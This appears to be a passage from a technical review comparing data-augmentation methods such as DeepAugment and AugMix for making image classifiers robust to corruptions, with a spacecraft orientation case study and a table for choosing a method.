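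In the rows before refinement, modern training, with stronger ordinary augmentation and better optimisation, lowers ResNet-50's score from 76.7 to 66.5. That is more than 60% of DeepAugment's gain, and clean accuracy also rises by five points. ConvNeXt-base scores 53.6, the same as ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix, and is far more accurate on clean photographs. But it has about 89 million parameters to ResNet-50's 25.5 million, so it needs more memory and computation every time someone uses it, while DeepAugment needs extra resources only during training.

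Pretraining can lower the mCE further. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning a model pretrained on a large dataset gives much better robustness than training from scratch. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers a very large vision transformer with an mCE of 31.4, compared with 44.5 for the ResNeXt-101 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix.

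A single score cannot show what DeepAugment would add to a pretrained model. Siedel and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on TinyImageNet, and stylised synthetic data raised its accuracy on corrupted pictures from 54.6% to 62.0%. They did not include DeepAugment in that test.

### A vision transformer for spacecraft

Park and D'Amico used DeepAugment with a pretrained vision transformer to estimate a satellite's orientation. A spacecraft approaching another has little computing power, and pictures from the actual encounter are not available in advance. An augmentation that adds no computation after training suits these limits well.

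The ViT-S/16 network trained on about 48,000 computer-generated pictures. The tests used 6,740 photographs taken under diffuse light, 2,791 taken under the sun lamp and the 25 pictures taken in space. Every version also trained with ordinary image changes such as blur, added noise and altered contrast. The table gives the average orientation error in degrees over three training runs.

| Further augmentation | Diffuse light | Sun lamp | In space |
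|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.49 | 13.18 | 36.45 |
| Style changes | 6.16 | 9.80 | 2.40 |
| Style changes and DeepAugment | 5.66 | 10.30 | 2.20 |
| DeepAugment and RandConv | 4.84 | 9.22 | 3.58 |
| All three | 4.68 | 8.50 | 2.22 |

Adding DeepAugment to style changes improved the result by half a degree under diffuse light and worsened it by half a degree under the lamp. Both differences are close to the variation between training runs. RandConv made a clearer improvement and is simpler to use. Style changes caused the largest drop in the last column, but that column averages only 25 pictures, so one estimate that points the satellite the wrong way can move the average by seven degrees.

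The comparison doesn't include DeepAugment alone, and Park and D'Amico used only CAE, so the results may understate what the full method can do. The task was also to measure orientation, which depends more on fine detail and exact positions than classifying an object does.

Other choices mattered more than any of the three augmentations. With all three in use, pretraining on ImageNet cut the same network's errors from 41.6 to 5.0 degrees under diffuse light and from 65.7 to 8.8 degrees under the lamp. Raising the picture size from 224 to 384 pixels then cut the errors by about a third. The larger pictures tripled the time per training step, but raised the time per estimate only from 22 to 27 milliseconds on a small processor of the kind a satellite might carry.

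### Available software

EasyRobust, by Mao and colleagues, is a free library for the neural network framework PyTorch. It includes 27 methods for making classifiers more robust, among them DeepAugment, AugMix and PRIME, and tests such as ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Its main advantage is that the methods share training settings, which makes comparisons between them fairer.

Published code is also available for AFA, DAMP, Suppress and Diversify, and the stylised synthetic data. AdA needs a new implementation, which adds programming time to its other requirements.

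### Choosing a method

The choice of method should depend first on the kind of pictures the classifier will see and then on the budget, because training on the wrong distortions improves accuracy little even when the budget is large. A few hundred labelled pictures from the place where the classifier will be used are worth collecting. With 500, the measured error rate is accurate to within about four percentage points, which is enough to detect a large gain but not to rank two similar methods.

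| Situation | Reasonable first choice | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| An ImageNet classifier for noisy or damaged photographs, with no budget for training | A released DeepAugment and AugMix classifier | Zoom blur and broad, cloudy damage improve little |
| Unknown corruptions and a small training budget | Modern training with AugMix, or DAMP | AugMix's consistency penalty triples the classifier's work |
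| Unknown corruptions, large photographs and ample disk space | DeepAugment with AugMix | Check accuracy on clean pictures |
| Drawings, toys and other renditions | A pretrained model whose data included them; otherwise DeepAugment with AugMix | More than half of ImageNet-R remained wrong for ResNet-50 |
| Renditions, with no space for stored copies | Noise2Net | Its effect on corruptions is unknown |
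| Pictures of 32 or 64 pixels | TrivialAugment with noise, or NoisyMix | Stylised synthetic data scores higher but takes more preparation |
| A known change, such as snow, with example pictures | A learned generator with random codes | Martínez-Martínez and colleagues recommend this when computation is limited |
| Room for a larger network in use | A larger pretrained model | Every prediction costs more |
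| Deliberate tampering with pixels | Pixel-level adversarial training | Accuracy on clean pictures falls |
| New places, viewpoints or designs | Training pictures that show them | DeepAugment made storefront recognition worse |
| A research budget, after trying DeepAugment and AugMix | AdA with EDSR and few search steps | Compare it with extra DeepAugment copies first |
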